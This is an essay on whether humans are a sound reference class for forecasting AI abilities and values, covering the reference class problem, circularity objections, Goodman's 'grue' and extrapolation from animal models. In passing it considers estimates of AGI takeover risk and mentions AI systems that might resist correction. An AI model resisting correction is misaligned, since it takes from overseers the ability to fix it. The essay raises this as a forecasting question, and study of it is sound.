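# Humans as a Reference Class for Predicting AI Systems

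## What it means to predict AI from humans

Forecasters often use facts about humans to predict artificial intelligence, because humans are by far the best-studied example of general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out almost any kind of task. They predict both what AI systems will be able to do and what they will value in this way. For example, a forecaster might infer that because humans who learn from others come to care about others, an AI that learns from humans may come to care about humans too.

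Logicians call an inference of this form a statistical syllogism. It runs:

- A certain proportion of the Fs are G.
- This thing is an F.
- So this thing is G, with a probability equal to that proportion.

Most flights land safely and this is a flight, so it will probably land safely. This inference can fail even when its premises are true, since a few flights crash. Flights are the reference class here, the group of known cases whose record we use to estimate something about a new case.

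In the example about caring, G is "cares about others". F is less obvious, but it has to include both humans and the AI, so perhaps it is "minds that learn from other minds". Nearly every member of that class with a long record is human. The airline passenger applies a record of flights to another flight, but the forecaster has to extend a record of humans to the wider class before applying it to a very different member. Much of the argument over human-based forecasts is about this extra step.

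### Choosing the class

Choosing a reference class is hard even when the new case is of a familiar kind. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of car insurance. An insurer can estimate a new customer's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow that group by age or type of car. Suppose the customer is nineteen, lives in a quiet town and drives an old estate car. Drivers in the town may have few accidents, nineteen-year-olds many, and owners of that car somewhere in between. The customer belongs to all three groups, so the estimate depends on which one the insurer uses. This is the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups with different records, and there is no obvious way to choose among them.

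John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it. Reichenbach's example, quoted in the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014), is a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. The estimate of his chance of dying depends on whether we compare him with men of forty or with people who have tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the answer was obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." By this rule, a doctor with good records of forty-year-old men with tuberculosis should use those.

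Each narrowing under the rule leaves fewer cases to count, and the narrowest class contains only the patient. On the usual reading, the rule also provides no answer when two classes have different rates and nobody has figures for people who belong to both. Thorn disputes that reading in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, arguing that a conclusion can be drawn in such cases. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng borrows from statistical model selection, which compares models by how well they fit the data and penalizes needless detail. His approach suits property valuation, where groupings can be tested against many past sales, but there is much less data for testing whether a record of humans carries over to machines.

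The narrowest class that contains a present-day language model is something like "neural networks trained on human text", which excludes humans. Where such systems already have a good record, forecasters following Reichenbach's rule would use that record rather than anything known about people. The human record becomes relevant again when the forecast concerns systems much more capable than any on record, or traits that nobody has yet managed to measure in machines. Forecasters most want help with these cases, which are also the ones where the human record is hardest to check.

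*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem extends well beyond frequentism, which identifies a probability with how often something happens in a class. Other views define probability as a share of equally possible outcomes, the degree to which evidence supports a claim, a physical tendency, or a person's degree of belief, and Hájek finds a variant of the problem in versions of all four. Other versions avoid it, but Hájek judges that they explain so little about probability that it becomes unclear why anyone should let it guide their expectations. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The man then has no single chance of dying, only a chance given that he is forty, a chance given that he has tuberculosis, and so on. Hájek concedes that, in practice, the doctor still has to pick a condition.

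Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine, objecting to a proposal to read probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan argues that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should count, and that the proposal doesn't settle this. The same problem arises for a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that some future AI will care about people and calls the figure a personal judgement. If the figure came from thinking about people, it still depends on a choice of reference class.

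The choice of reference class for the inference about caring depends on why people care. Two commenters debated this under the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's post *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022). One put human-like AI in the class "that contains humans and nearly nothing else", and held that most human social behaviour grows out of learning, driven by curiosity and a few simple emotions such as empathy. The other replied that fairness, guilt, affection and the desire for revenge come from reactions that the genome specifies, and that an AI could invent better solar cells without any of them. The second commenter cited as evidence sociopaths, who can be clever and competent even though some of their social drives are weak.

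Both commenters accepted that some of the emotional machinery is innate, but they disagreed about how much. The more of human caring that comes from learning, the better the case for a class such as "minds that learn from others", which would include the AI. If most of it comes from inherited instinct, the better class is "animals with evolved social instincts", which excludes the AI unless its designers build something similar. Evidence about what produces human caring might settle which class is better, but more examples of people who care about each other would not.

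### Sample, scale and anchor

So far humans have served as a sample, that is, evidence about what minds are like. When comparing AI with humans, people also use them as a scale and as an anchor, and the three uses are easy to confuse.

The sample use is the one that matters most for predictions about values. It also bears on abilities, though often in a weaker form. If humans can do something, then some physical system can do it. A single case proves that something is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is, and whether humans count as one case or billions depends on the question. Each person is a separate observation for a claim about how people vary. But all people share a species, an evolutionary history and a kind of body, so they are closer to a single observation for a claim about how minds in general turn out.

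Steinhardt took the second view in *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), a post that assigns weights to the things one might reason from when predicting future AI. The machine learning of the time got a weight of 4, complex systems got 3 and thought experiments got 2. Humans got 0.3, less than 3% of the total, because Steinhardt thought broad classes deserve more weight than any single example. A commenter objected that such weights mean little without a definite question, because future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and differ in others. Steinhardt agreed that it is better to examine concrete disagreements, but thought the list useful for revealing them. The objection seems right, at least in that a weight of 0.3 might be far too low for predicting which mistakes a model picks up from human writing and far too high for predicting whether it gets tired.

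Humans can serve as a scale for measuring ability. Kulveit (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, observes that AI benchmarks often take human performance as their main yardstick, from language tests to the board game Go. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, compare a human-based unit of ability to horsepower, which James Watt defined by what a horse can do and which is now used for all sorts of machines. Measuring an engine in horsepower doesn't imply that it resembles a horse in other ways. Likewise, a model can score at "human level" on an exam without having anything else in common with the people who took it.

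The unit does need careful definition. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues give the average for experts in the field as about 70%. A model with the same score matches those experts on those questions, and presumably far outdoes most other people. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) accordingly describes human-level intelligence as "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". To get round this, Romero and colleagues propose to rate each question by the share of the whole world's population that would answer it correctly. If that share is p, the question's level is

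L = −log_B(p),

where B is a base that they estimate from human test results. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer sits at level 2, and a question that one in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they have a language model estimate how everyone would do from the results of the groups who did take the tests.

A scale of this kind applies almost only to abilities, since values can't be ranked from easy to hard in the same way. It also relies on the factual assumption that tasks harder for people tend to be harder for machines, which is a weaker assumption than the sample use makes. Romero and colleagues defend this with earlier experiments on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which models succeeded less often as difficulty rose. They also cite work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which rates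 software tasks by how long they take a person and finds that models succeed less often on the longer ones.

The anchor use starts a calculation from a single human quantity. The best-known example is the computing power of the brain. A forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs, assumes that an AI of similar ability would need about as many, and works out when that much computing will be affordable. This predicts when an AI could have that ability, but not what goals it would have. (Steinhardt uses "anchors" more broadly, for anything a forecaster might reason from.) Narayanan and Kapoor object that both the estimate for the brain and the assumption that an AI would need as much are much less reliable than the physics behind forecasts of asteroid impacts.

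Confusing these uses leads to bad arguments. Someone who says that AI has reached human level and will therefore want what humans want has switched from using humans as a scale to using them as a sample, without giving a reason. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. If a forecast that started from the brain's computing power got the date wrong, that would be weak evidence about whether people are a good guide to what machines will value.

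### What the choice of class can do to a number

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk of catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities beyond those of people. He collected groups of past events to which the arrival of such a system might belong and looked at how often the events in each group had ended badly. He wanted a prior, a starting probability to adjust using more specific arguments. The prior for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the group and how it was interpreted.

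For each class Freitas-Groff gave two weighted averages of the estimates. These are the figures for a fifty-year period:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Harm from AI systems up to that time | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
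| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The arithmetic mean in the top row is more than a thousand times the one in the bottom row. The result also depends on the averaging method, since the arithmetic mean across all the classes combined is about 4% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%.

Only the top row uses humans as a sample, and it shows how much an estimate can change when the same facts are described differently. About half of all megafauna species, the large animals, died out shortly after humans arrived. If the class is "humans", the rate is 50%. But other great apes are also intelligent by animal standards, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, none of them had driven another species to extinction. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape lowers the rate to 6.25%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%.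 Counting by genus, the next grouping up from species, gives 67% for humans, 16.8% for great apes and 0.93% for primates.

Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough, non-academic and full of subjective judgement calls, and did not offer the priors as the final word. The document also responds to a common complaint that this kind of forecasting ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps putting forward the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results helps to show what range is reasonable, and that readers can at least see which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. In this case, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

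The last part of that answer is good, and probably describes the best use of the table. The claim about plausibility is harder to support. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the class of more intelligent species, partly because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence as such and so should hold for animals too. That reason did not come from the extinction figures. Narayanan and Kapoor consider attempts of this sort, including those based on animal extinctions, and conclude that they reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that the lack of a suitable class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since even the insurer relies on some intuition in choosing one. But they suggest the choice might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%, whereas choosing between humans and primates changed Freitas-Groff's figure by a factor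 of 450.

Some critics argue that human-based forecasts are circular, which is a more basic objection than that the numbers vary. One charge, definitional circularity, is that forecasters define the features they want to predict, such as intelligence or caring, by reference to humans, and so build the human baseline into the answer before looking at any evidence. The other, the extrapolator's circle, is that showing an AI system is similar enough to humans requires already knowing what the comparison was meant to reveal about that system.

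## The objection that the features are defined by reference to humans

If the charge of definitional circularity succeeds, it defeats a human-based forecast however much anyone later learns about AI systems. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place, but it can run as follows:

1. People settled what words such as "kind", "curious" and "generally intelligent" mean by looking at humans.
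2. So humans score high on these features by construction.
3. A forecast that starts from the human score carries this construction over to AI.
4. So the forecast provides no independent information about AI.

Critics have mostly defended the first two steps. The last two are a reconstruction of the steps needed to extend the objection to forecasts about AI.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes similar circular reasoning in biology. Many people believe that general intelligence makes a species successful, but they tend to measure success by technology, complex culture and how far a species has reshaped its surroundings, all of which general intelligence produces. Humans come first by these measures, and their intelligence appears to be the reason. If we measured success by how long a lineage has lasted, horseshoe crabs would rank far above humans.

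The objection infers that humans score high on a feature because people learned the word for it from human examples. This inference is weaker for "kind" than for "generally intelligent". People also learned the word "tall" by looking at people, but it distinguishes some people from others, so it doesn't follow that people in general are tall. "Kind" works in much the same way, since plenty of people are unkind. The model for general intelligence was the whole species, so it is much harder to imagine discovering that humans lack it. This may be why the published versions of the objection are mostly about ability.

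### The human standard of intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject the idea that AI climbs a single scale from narrow skills, through human level, to superintelligence. They argue that human-level intelligence is a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard".

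People revise the standard for intelligence when machines catch up to it. Mastery of chess once seemed a peak of human intellect, but after computers mastered the game, people decided that playing it well showed much less intelligence than they had thought.

The vagueness comes from combining many abilities into one verdict. Suppose an AI scores 9 out of 10 for recalling facts and 3 for handling objects, while a person scores 5 and 8. If recall gets 80% of the weight, the AI scores higher overall, by 7.8 to 5.6. If it gets 40%, the person scores higher, by 6.8 to 5.4. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any set of weights is arbitrary, and that an equally plausible set could always give a very different result. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that it is unclear which humans to compare the AI with, because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools.

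Disputes about actual systems show the effect. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the resulting debate largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the standard unprincipled because nothing seems to justify choosing our species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so we could just as well measure AI against them. People learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic, have a small working memory and do arithmetic slowly. A standard modelled on us will give a lot of weight to learning language and little to logic, memory and arithmetic. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues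 that a definition centred on humans cannot claim to be general. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues and Morris and colleagues take the opposing view, that humans are the only example of generality we have. That is a good reason to start with humans, but it doesn't show that human strengths are the right measure of everything else.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants to announce the year in which AI will reach human level, but not all of them make the forecast circular. A shifting or vague standard makes a forecast hard to score without guaranteeing the answer. The question about apes comes closer to showing circularity, because it suggests that humans come out on top only because humans chose the measure. But it is mainly a problem for the overall label "human level". If a forecaster predicts that by 2030 a robot will be able to load any household dishwasher, the idea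 for the task came from human kitchens, but defining the task that way doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed.

### Where a word comes from and what it is true of

The weakest step in the argument is from humans having the features by construction to AI systems having them by construction. In the 1790s French scientists defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, so the Earth was about 40 million metres around by construction. But astronomers can measure a star in metres without circularity, because the definition doesn't determine the star's size.

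Someone might object that a forecaster who reasons from humans is guessing about the AI, not measuring it. Similarly, an astronomer who has seen only Earth might guess that Mars is also 40 million metres around. The guess is poor because it rests on one planet, but it isn't circular, because measuring Mars would show that it is wrong. Mars is about 21 million metres around. A forecast based on humans can be weak in the same way and still make a claim about AI.

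The human origin of a word doesn't necessarily make a forecast that uses it uninformative. One way to check is to describe the feature again as behaviour that an observer could recognise without knowing what people do. If the forecast still rules out some of the things an AI might do when it uses this description, the word's human origin did no harm.

Caring about others can be defined without reference to humans. We might say that an agent cares about others if it regularly gives up something it is working to get so that another agent gets more of what that agent wants, even when no reward or punishment depends on it. An observer could apply this definition to people, crows or software. Many people behave this way, some of them rarely, but observation could have shown otherwise. The forecast that an AI that learns from humans will also behave this way can be tested. Researchers could have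 the AI play for points alongside a second player, with chances to give that player some of its own points and no sign that anyone is checking for generosity. If it keeps every point, that counts against the forecast.

The new description leaves out feelings, which many people would say are part of caring, and the game provides no direct evidence about them. A system might also share points only because its developers trained it on similar games. Both are reasons to interpret the result carefully, but neither makes the prediction true by definition.

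"Human-like" fails the test, because humans are human-like whatever they do, and removing humans from the description leaves nothing to look for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel openly define their term "familiar intelligence" by reference to humans, since something has it to the degree that it thinks like us. They contrast it with the "strange intelligence" they expect from AI, and point out that even "us" needs defining, since a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking may be less familiar to an American student than a neighbour's. A forecaster who predicts human-like AI can fix this by replacing the word with specific claims that can be tested separately, such as that the system will fall for the same optical illusions as people.

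"Generally intelligent" is a harder case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves define intelligence without humans, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, discuss a mathematical version by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

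Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ(π)

Here π is the agent, V_μ(π) is how well it does in environment μ, and w_μ is the weight given to that environment. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its results over all environments. The formula doesn't mention humans, but someone has to choose the weights, and giving more weight to offices than to coral reefs defines intelligence partly by reference to humans.

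Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a deeper objection from those who think that intelligence is many separate capacities. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. A researcher may want to compare ants and people on the shared problem of planning a route, but on this view the problem seems shared only because the observer projects human-like goals onto ants. This objection seems less damaging to forecasts than to theories of what intelligence is, because we can check whether the ant gets home without settling what problem it was solving. A forecast about general intelligence can be checked the same way to the extent that it reduces to such results, with their weights stated beforehand.

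### Goodman's "grue"

A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman suggests that forecasters can't answer this objection by looking for a vocabulary with no human bias, because no vocabulary is neutral in the way that would require.

Suppose a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 1 January 2040 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and also grue, because people examined them all before 2040. The same observations therefore seem to support two conclusions, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. These conclusions conflict over any emerald not examined before 2040, which would have to be blue to be grue. Nobody expects blue emeralds in 2040, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why the evidence favours green ones.

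The form of a word's definition doesn't show whether the word is safe for prediction. "Grue" is defined with a date, but "green" can be defined the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, Goodman argued this by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, and bleen otherwise".

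We can build the same puzzle for minds. Say that a mind is "cind" if it is made of living cells and cares about others, or if it is not made of living cells and doesn't care about others. People are made of living cells, so every caring person is also cind. The human record therefore fits the claim that minds that learn from others become cind as well as it fits the claim that they become caring. But the two claims give opposite forecasts for an AI running on silicon chips, and observing more people could never decide between them.

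The forecaster can't say that the human record alone supports the prediction of a caring AI. Banning words that refer to humans doesn't solve the problem for the critic, though, because any replacement will also have rivals like "cind". A concept also isn't disqualified just because it refers to something particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a concept that cosmologists can use in good hypotheses even though it depends on a particular time.

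Some vocabularies are still better than others. A gemologist would expect to lose money by betting on grue emeralds. Philosophers call a feature projectible if we can reasonably expect its observed pattern to hold in unobserved cases, and Goodman decides which features qualify by looking at how people have used them in the past. People have made many predictions using "green" and hardly any using "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, in Goodman's term. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched terms.

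Entrenchment provides only limited support for human-based forecasts. "Caring" is far more entrenched than "cind", but people have mostly used it to predict how other people, and some animals, will behave. That record is a reason to keep using the word for people and those animals, and a weaker reason to expect it to work for machines. Words applied to AI can build up their own record as people use them to make predictions and check the results.

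Goodman also pointed out that finding one piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that other pieces do, but finding one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that the other men are. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so grammar can't explain the difference. A forecaster who infers from human caring that AI systems will care assumes that caring is more like conductivity than like being a third son, and examining the word "caring" won't show whether that is right.

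Some philosophers think Goodman was wrong to blame the predicate. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, proposes that all predicates are equal for induction and that the grue inference fails for some other reason. Roberts starts from the statistical syllogism and stresses that it no longer applies when we know something relevant about the individual. If most Swedes are socialists and Petersen is a Swede, we may guess that Petersen is a socialist, but not if we also know that Petersen belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. On this approach, a critic of human-based forecasts would do better to look for facts about AI systems that make them less likely than people to care, because objections to the word "care" would be irrelevant.

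### When a circle does harm

Any remaining circularity may be harmless. The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that circularity is common in good science. A critic who finds it therefore still has to show that it is harmful in this case.

Norton sorts circles by their effect on the claims involved. Some lead to contradiction. The best-known example is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Others allow several answers that fit equally well. Many are harmless. In a yin-yang symbol with a total area of 1, the black area equals the white area, and the white area equals 1 minus the black area. Each area depends on the other, and both are one half.

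Early atomic theory shows how a circle can leave a question open. To work out how many atoms of each element make up a molecule of water, John Dalton needed the relative weights of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, but to get those weights he needed the formula for water. Water contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H2O, about sixteen times. Dalton's evidence fitted either formula, and he chose HO. Chemists took more than half a century to find enough other facts to show that the formula is H2O.

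In radiocarbon dating, researchers estimate the age of an old object from how much of its radioactive carbon has decayed, which requires knowing how much it had at the start. They first assumed that the starting level had always been the same as today's, and got dates that contradicted those of historians. They then used objects of known historical age to work out the levels in earlier centuries, and corrected the method. Radiocarbon and historical dates now help to check each other, so the reasoning is still circular, but it no longer leads to a contradiction.

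Human-based definitions of general intelligence most resemble Dalton's problem. We need to know what general intelligence is to decide how much weight each task should get, but we can't find out what it is without knowing which tasks matter most. New facts might break the circle. For example, if the abilities of many very different AI systems rose and fell together across unrelated tasks, that would be some evidence for a single underlying capacity, and the weights would matter much less.

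The circle may also never be broken by any facts. Norton suggests that the question may then be a matter of convention, which people can settle by choice. Einstein thought this was true of whether two distant events happen at the same time. To check this with light signals, we need to know the speed of light in one direction, but to measure that speed we need clocks that already agree at both places. Einstein therefore stipulated that light takes the same time each way. The argument over "sparks" of general intelligence may be similar, since both sides largely agreed on what the model could do. Norton's draft chapter *Circularity* (2020) adds that an open circle causes trouble only when someone pretends that it has settled the question. By that standard, people can choose a definition of general intelligence as long as they don't present the choice as a discovery about AI.

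The circles that Norton calls harmless belong to mature sciences, in which a large body of evidence determines the answer. Forecasters don't yet have that kind of evidence about what AI systems will value. So Norton's argument shows that the critic has to identify the harm in a human-based forecast's circle, but not that the circle is harmless.

### Thermometers without a true thermometer

Even if a forecaster has to start from a human-based concept, later work may be able to correct it. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang found a case in which this happened. In *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an episode of The HPS Podcast, he describes getting stuck on the simple question of how we know that our thermometers are correct. A mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding evenly as it warms. To test this, we would plot the volume of mercury against the real temperature,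 but that requires a thermometer we already trust. A good theory of heat might tell us how mercury expands, but we also need a thermometer to develop that theory.

NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*, on Chang's book of that name, give figures for three thermometers adjusted to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. Nobody had a correct thermometer to check them against.

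People had begun with something even less reliable, the feeling of hot and cold. They came to trust liquid in a glass tube because it rose when things felt warmer. Then they found cases where the tube and the feeling didn't match. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both into the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the tube gives a single reading. Scientists decided to trust the tube over the hand, even though the hand had been their reason for trusting the tube.

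In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass read 360.5 and 354. Air thermometers did much better. Two that contained air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that Regnault hadn't found an unquestionable starting point. He even used a mercury thermometer to correct for a small amount of air in the apparatus's thin tubes, where the thermometer's errors made little difference.

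Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn more, and use what they learn to improve the standard. The NYU notes distinguish two kinds of improvement. In enrichment, researchers keep the old standard and make it more precise or more widely useful, as when people added numbers to the glass tube. In self-correction, researchers change the standard itself because of what they found by using it. Chang compares this to looking through scratched glasses and seeing the scratches on them.

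This makes the shifting standard of intelligence look more reasonable. People thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, built machines that played it well and could do little else, and concluded that they had been wrong about chess. This looks like self-correction. But dropping each test simply because a machine has passed it would not be an improvement. People who revise the standard need a reason that doesn't depend on whether they like the result, as Regnault had for preferring air thermometers.

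The concept of intelligence may also not improve the way the concept of temperature did. Regnault's test assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers with different readings can't both be right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence is a single quantity. If they are right, two well-made tests can rank the same AI systems differently without either being faulty, and there may be nothing for the tests to converge on. A test also may not measure the same thing in machines as it does in people. Chang accepts that iteration sometimes leads nowhere, as in alchemy, and that there is no fixed procedure for getting from one stage to the next. The history of thermometry is good evidence that a concept can start from humans and still improve, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will.

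### Where the objection still holds

A list of features can be biased even when every feature on it passes the redescription test. Suppose a researcher picks twenty abilities because people have them, describes each one without mentioning humans, tests an AI and reports that it has 60% of general intelligence. The twenty results may be sound, but the 60% is an artefact of the list, and so is the 100% that people would get. People would score badly too if the list included enough things they can't do, such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples of detecting electrical fields in water and working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

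For values, the main danger of starting from humans is leaving out an important trait. A forecaster who starts there will ask whether AI systems will be kind, fair, loyal or vengeful, because people are sometimes all of these, but might never ask how a system will treat copies of itself, which no human has had to decide. Every forecast could be right and the most important trait could still be missing. One remedy is to choose traits by their consequences, for example by asking what would lead a system to resist correction, and only then check whether humans have them.

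Choosing tasks because humans do them is harmless when the question is about humans. An employer who wants to know whether an AI can replace an accountant should test it on what accountants do. It becomes a problem if the employer then treats the result as a measure of intelligence in general.

The objection also holds against claims that no behaviour by an AI could contradict. Suppose someone predicts that any truly intelligent AI will care about others, and says of every capable but indifferent system that it wasn't truly intelligent. Caring has then become part of what "truly intelligent" means, so the prediction can't fail and doesn't help anyone predict how the next system will behave. Sceptics can make the same mistake by dismissing every generous act by a machine as imitation, however the machine came to do it. The simplest safeguard in either case is to say beforehand what would count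 as failure. In the points game, for instance, a forecaster who expects the AI to care might agree to give up the prediction if the AI passes over fewer than one point in a hundred.

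## The objection that similarity cannot be known in advance

A forecaster who defines caring without mentioning humans, and says beforehand what would count as failure, still has no good reason to expect an AI to care without evidence that it resembles people in whatever makes people care. The extrapolator's circle is the objection that nobody can get this evidence without studying the AI so closely that they would learn directly whether it cares, and would no longer need the human record. This objection concerns evidence, unlike definitional circularity, which concerns what words mean.

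The argument comes from a dispute over animal experiments. Researchers who want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people can't ethically give it to people, so they give it to rats. The result is a good guide only if the chemical works in a similar way in both species. LaFollette and Shanks (1996) argue in *Evading Causal Disanalogy* that researchers who knew it did would already know much of what they wanted to learn about the human disease, so the experiments become less necessary as the evidence that rats are a good model improves.

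LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, had already granted that animals are a good source of ideas about people. Their example is phenol, a toxic compound that the body gets rid of by attaching it to other substances. Pigs use glucuronic acid for 95% of it, so a researcher who had studied pigs might expect people to do the same. A researcher who had studied rats, which use sulphate for 45%, might expect sulphate to matter more. People use sulphate for 80% and glucuronic acid for 12%. The rat was the better guide, but researchers had to test people to find that out. If the same is true of forecasts about AI, the human record can suggest that an AI might come to care, but only tests on the AI can show whether it does.

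### Assuming similarity by default

One reply is that we should extrapolate unless we know of a relevant difference. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who named the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls this rule simple induction. Trott, reviewing the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that the rule oddly makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least about the two populations, because that is when we know of the fewest differences between them.

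We already know many differences between people and AI systems, so a forecaster who follows the rule has to say which ones matter. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that the rule fails however strict we make it. If any difference blocks the inference, we can never extrapolate, because there is always some difference. If we instead require a compelling reason to expect a difference, we will make many bad inferences, because we often lack such a reason even when the difference exists. Reiss accepts that some results carry over safely. For example, parachutes prevent injuries in almost any group of people, because the effect is so large that differences in how easily bones break hardly matter. Caring seems less likely to carry over safely, since it varies a lot even among people.

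The early history of statins, which lower cholesterol, shows what can be lost by following the default. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* (Parkkinen and Williamson, 2020) describes how Akira Endo's team isolated the first statin in 1972 and tested it on rats. It had almost no effect on their cholesterol, and the company effectively dropped it. Endo kept studying the drug and found that the rat liver responds by producing more of the enzyme it blocks, which cancels the effect. The drug did work in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now a standard treatment for people.

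Choosing a close relative doesn't remove the risk. Chimpanzees share about 99% of their protein-coding gene sequences with us, but Green (2024) notes in *Animal Models of Human Disease* that the chimpanzees researchers infected with HIV in the 1980s and 1990s did not develop the AIDS symptoms seen in people.

A good track record may not help much either. Suppose rats and people have reacted in the same way to 80% of the chemicals tried on both. LaFollette and Shanks object that we can apply this figure to a new chemical only if the earlier ones were representative. If most of them came from one chemical family, the figure mainly describes that family. Similarly, a good record of predicting from human psychology which mistakes a language model will make is weak evidence about whether human psychology also predicts what the model will value.

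### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel's own answer is that we can learn enough about the target to trust an extrapolation without learning everything about it. The method, comparative process tracing, has four steps:

1. Work out how the cause produces the effect in the base, stage by stage.
2. Identify the stages where the base and the target are most likely to differ in ways that matter.
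3. Compare the two populations at those stages, or at a later stage where any such difference would show.
4. If they are similar there, infer that the cause has the same kind of effect in the target.

The third step lets researchers skip most of the work. Suppose that in the base population C affects Y through the chain C → A → B → D → Y, and that all of C's influence must pass through D. If changing C also changes D in the target population, then any differences at A and B did not stop the influence, and researchers don't need to examine those stages. They still need some reason to think that D affects Y in both populations.

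Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that some moulds produce. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are resistant. People who had consumed aflatoxin had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers couldn't ethically run a trial on people, so they needed to know whether people respond more like rats or mice.

The liver first turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound and then neutralises some of it, largely by attaching a molecule called glutathione. Some of what remains binds to DNA, where it can cause the mutations that lead to cancer. According to the studies Steel relies on, the first reaction is similar in mice, rats and people, and is fastest in mice, but mice are much better than rats or people at neutralising the product. Researchers could also compare the DNA damage in rats with the damage in human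 cells grown in a dish, and the human cells looked more like those of rats than those of mice. Steel concludes that the rat was the better model, a conclusion that didn't require anyone to give aflatoxin to a person or trace the whole path to a human tumour.

Other evidence supports the choice of stage. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation* reports that mice become sensitive to aflatoxin when researchers disable a single gene involved in neutralising it. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* reports that wild turkeys have liver enzymes that neutralise the compound and are fairly resistant, whereas domestic turkeys lack working versions of these enzymes and are extremely sensitive.

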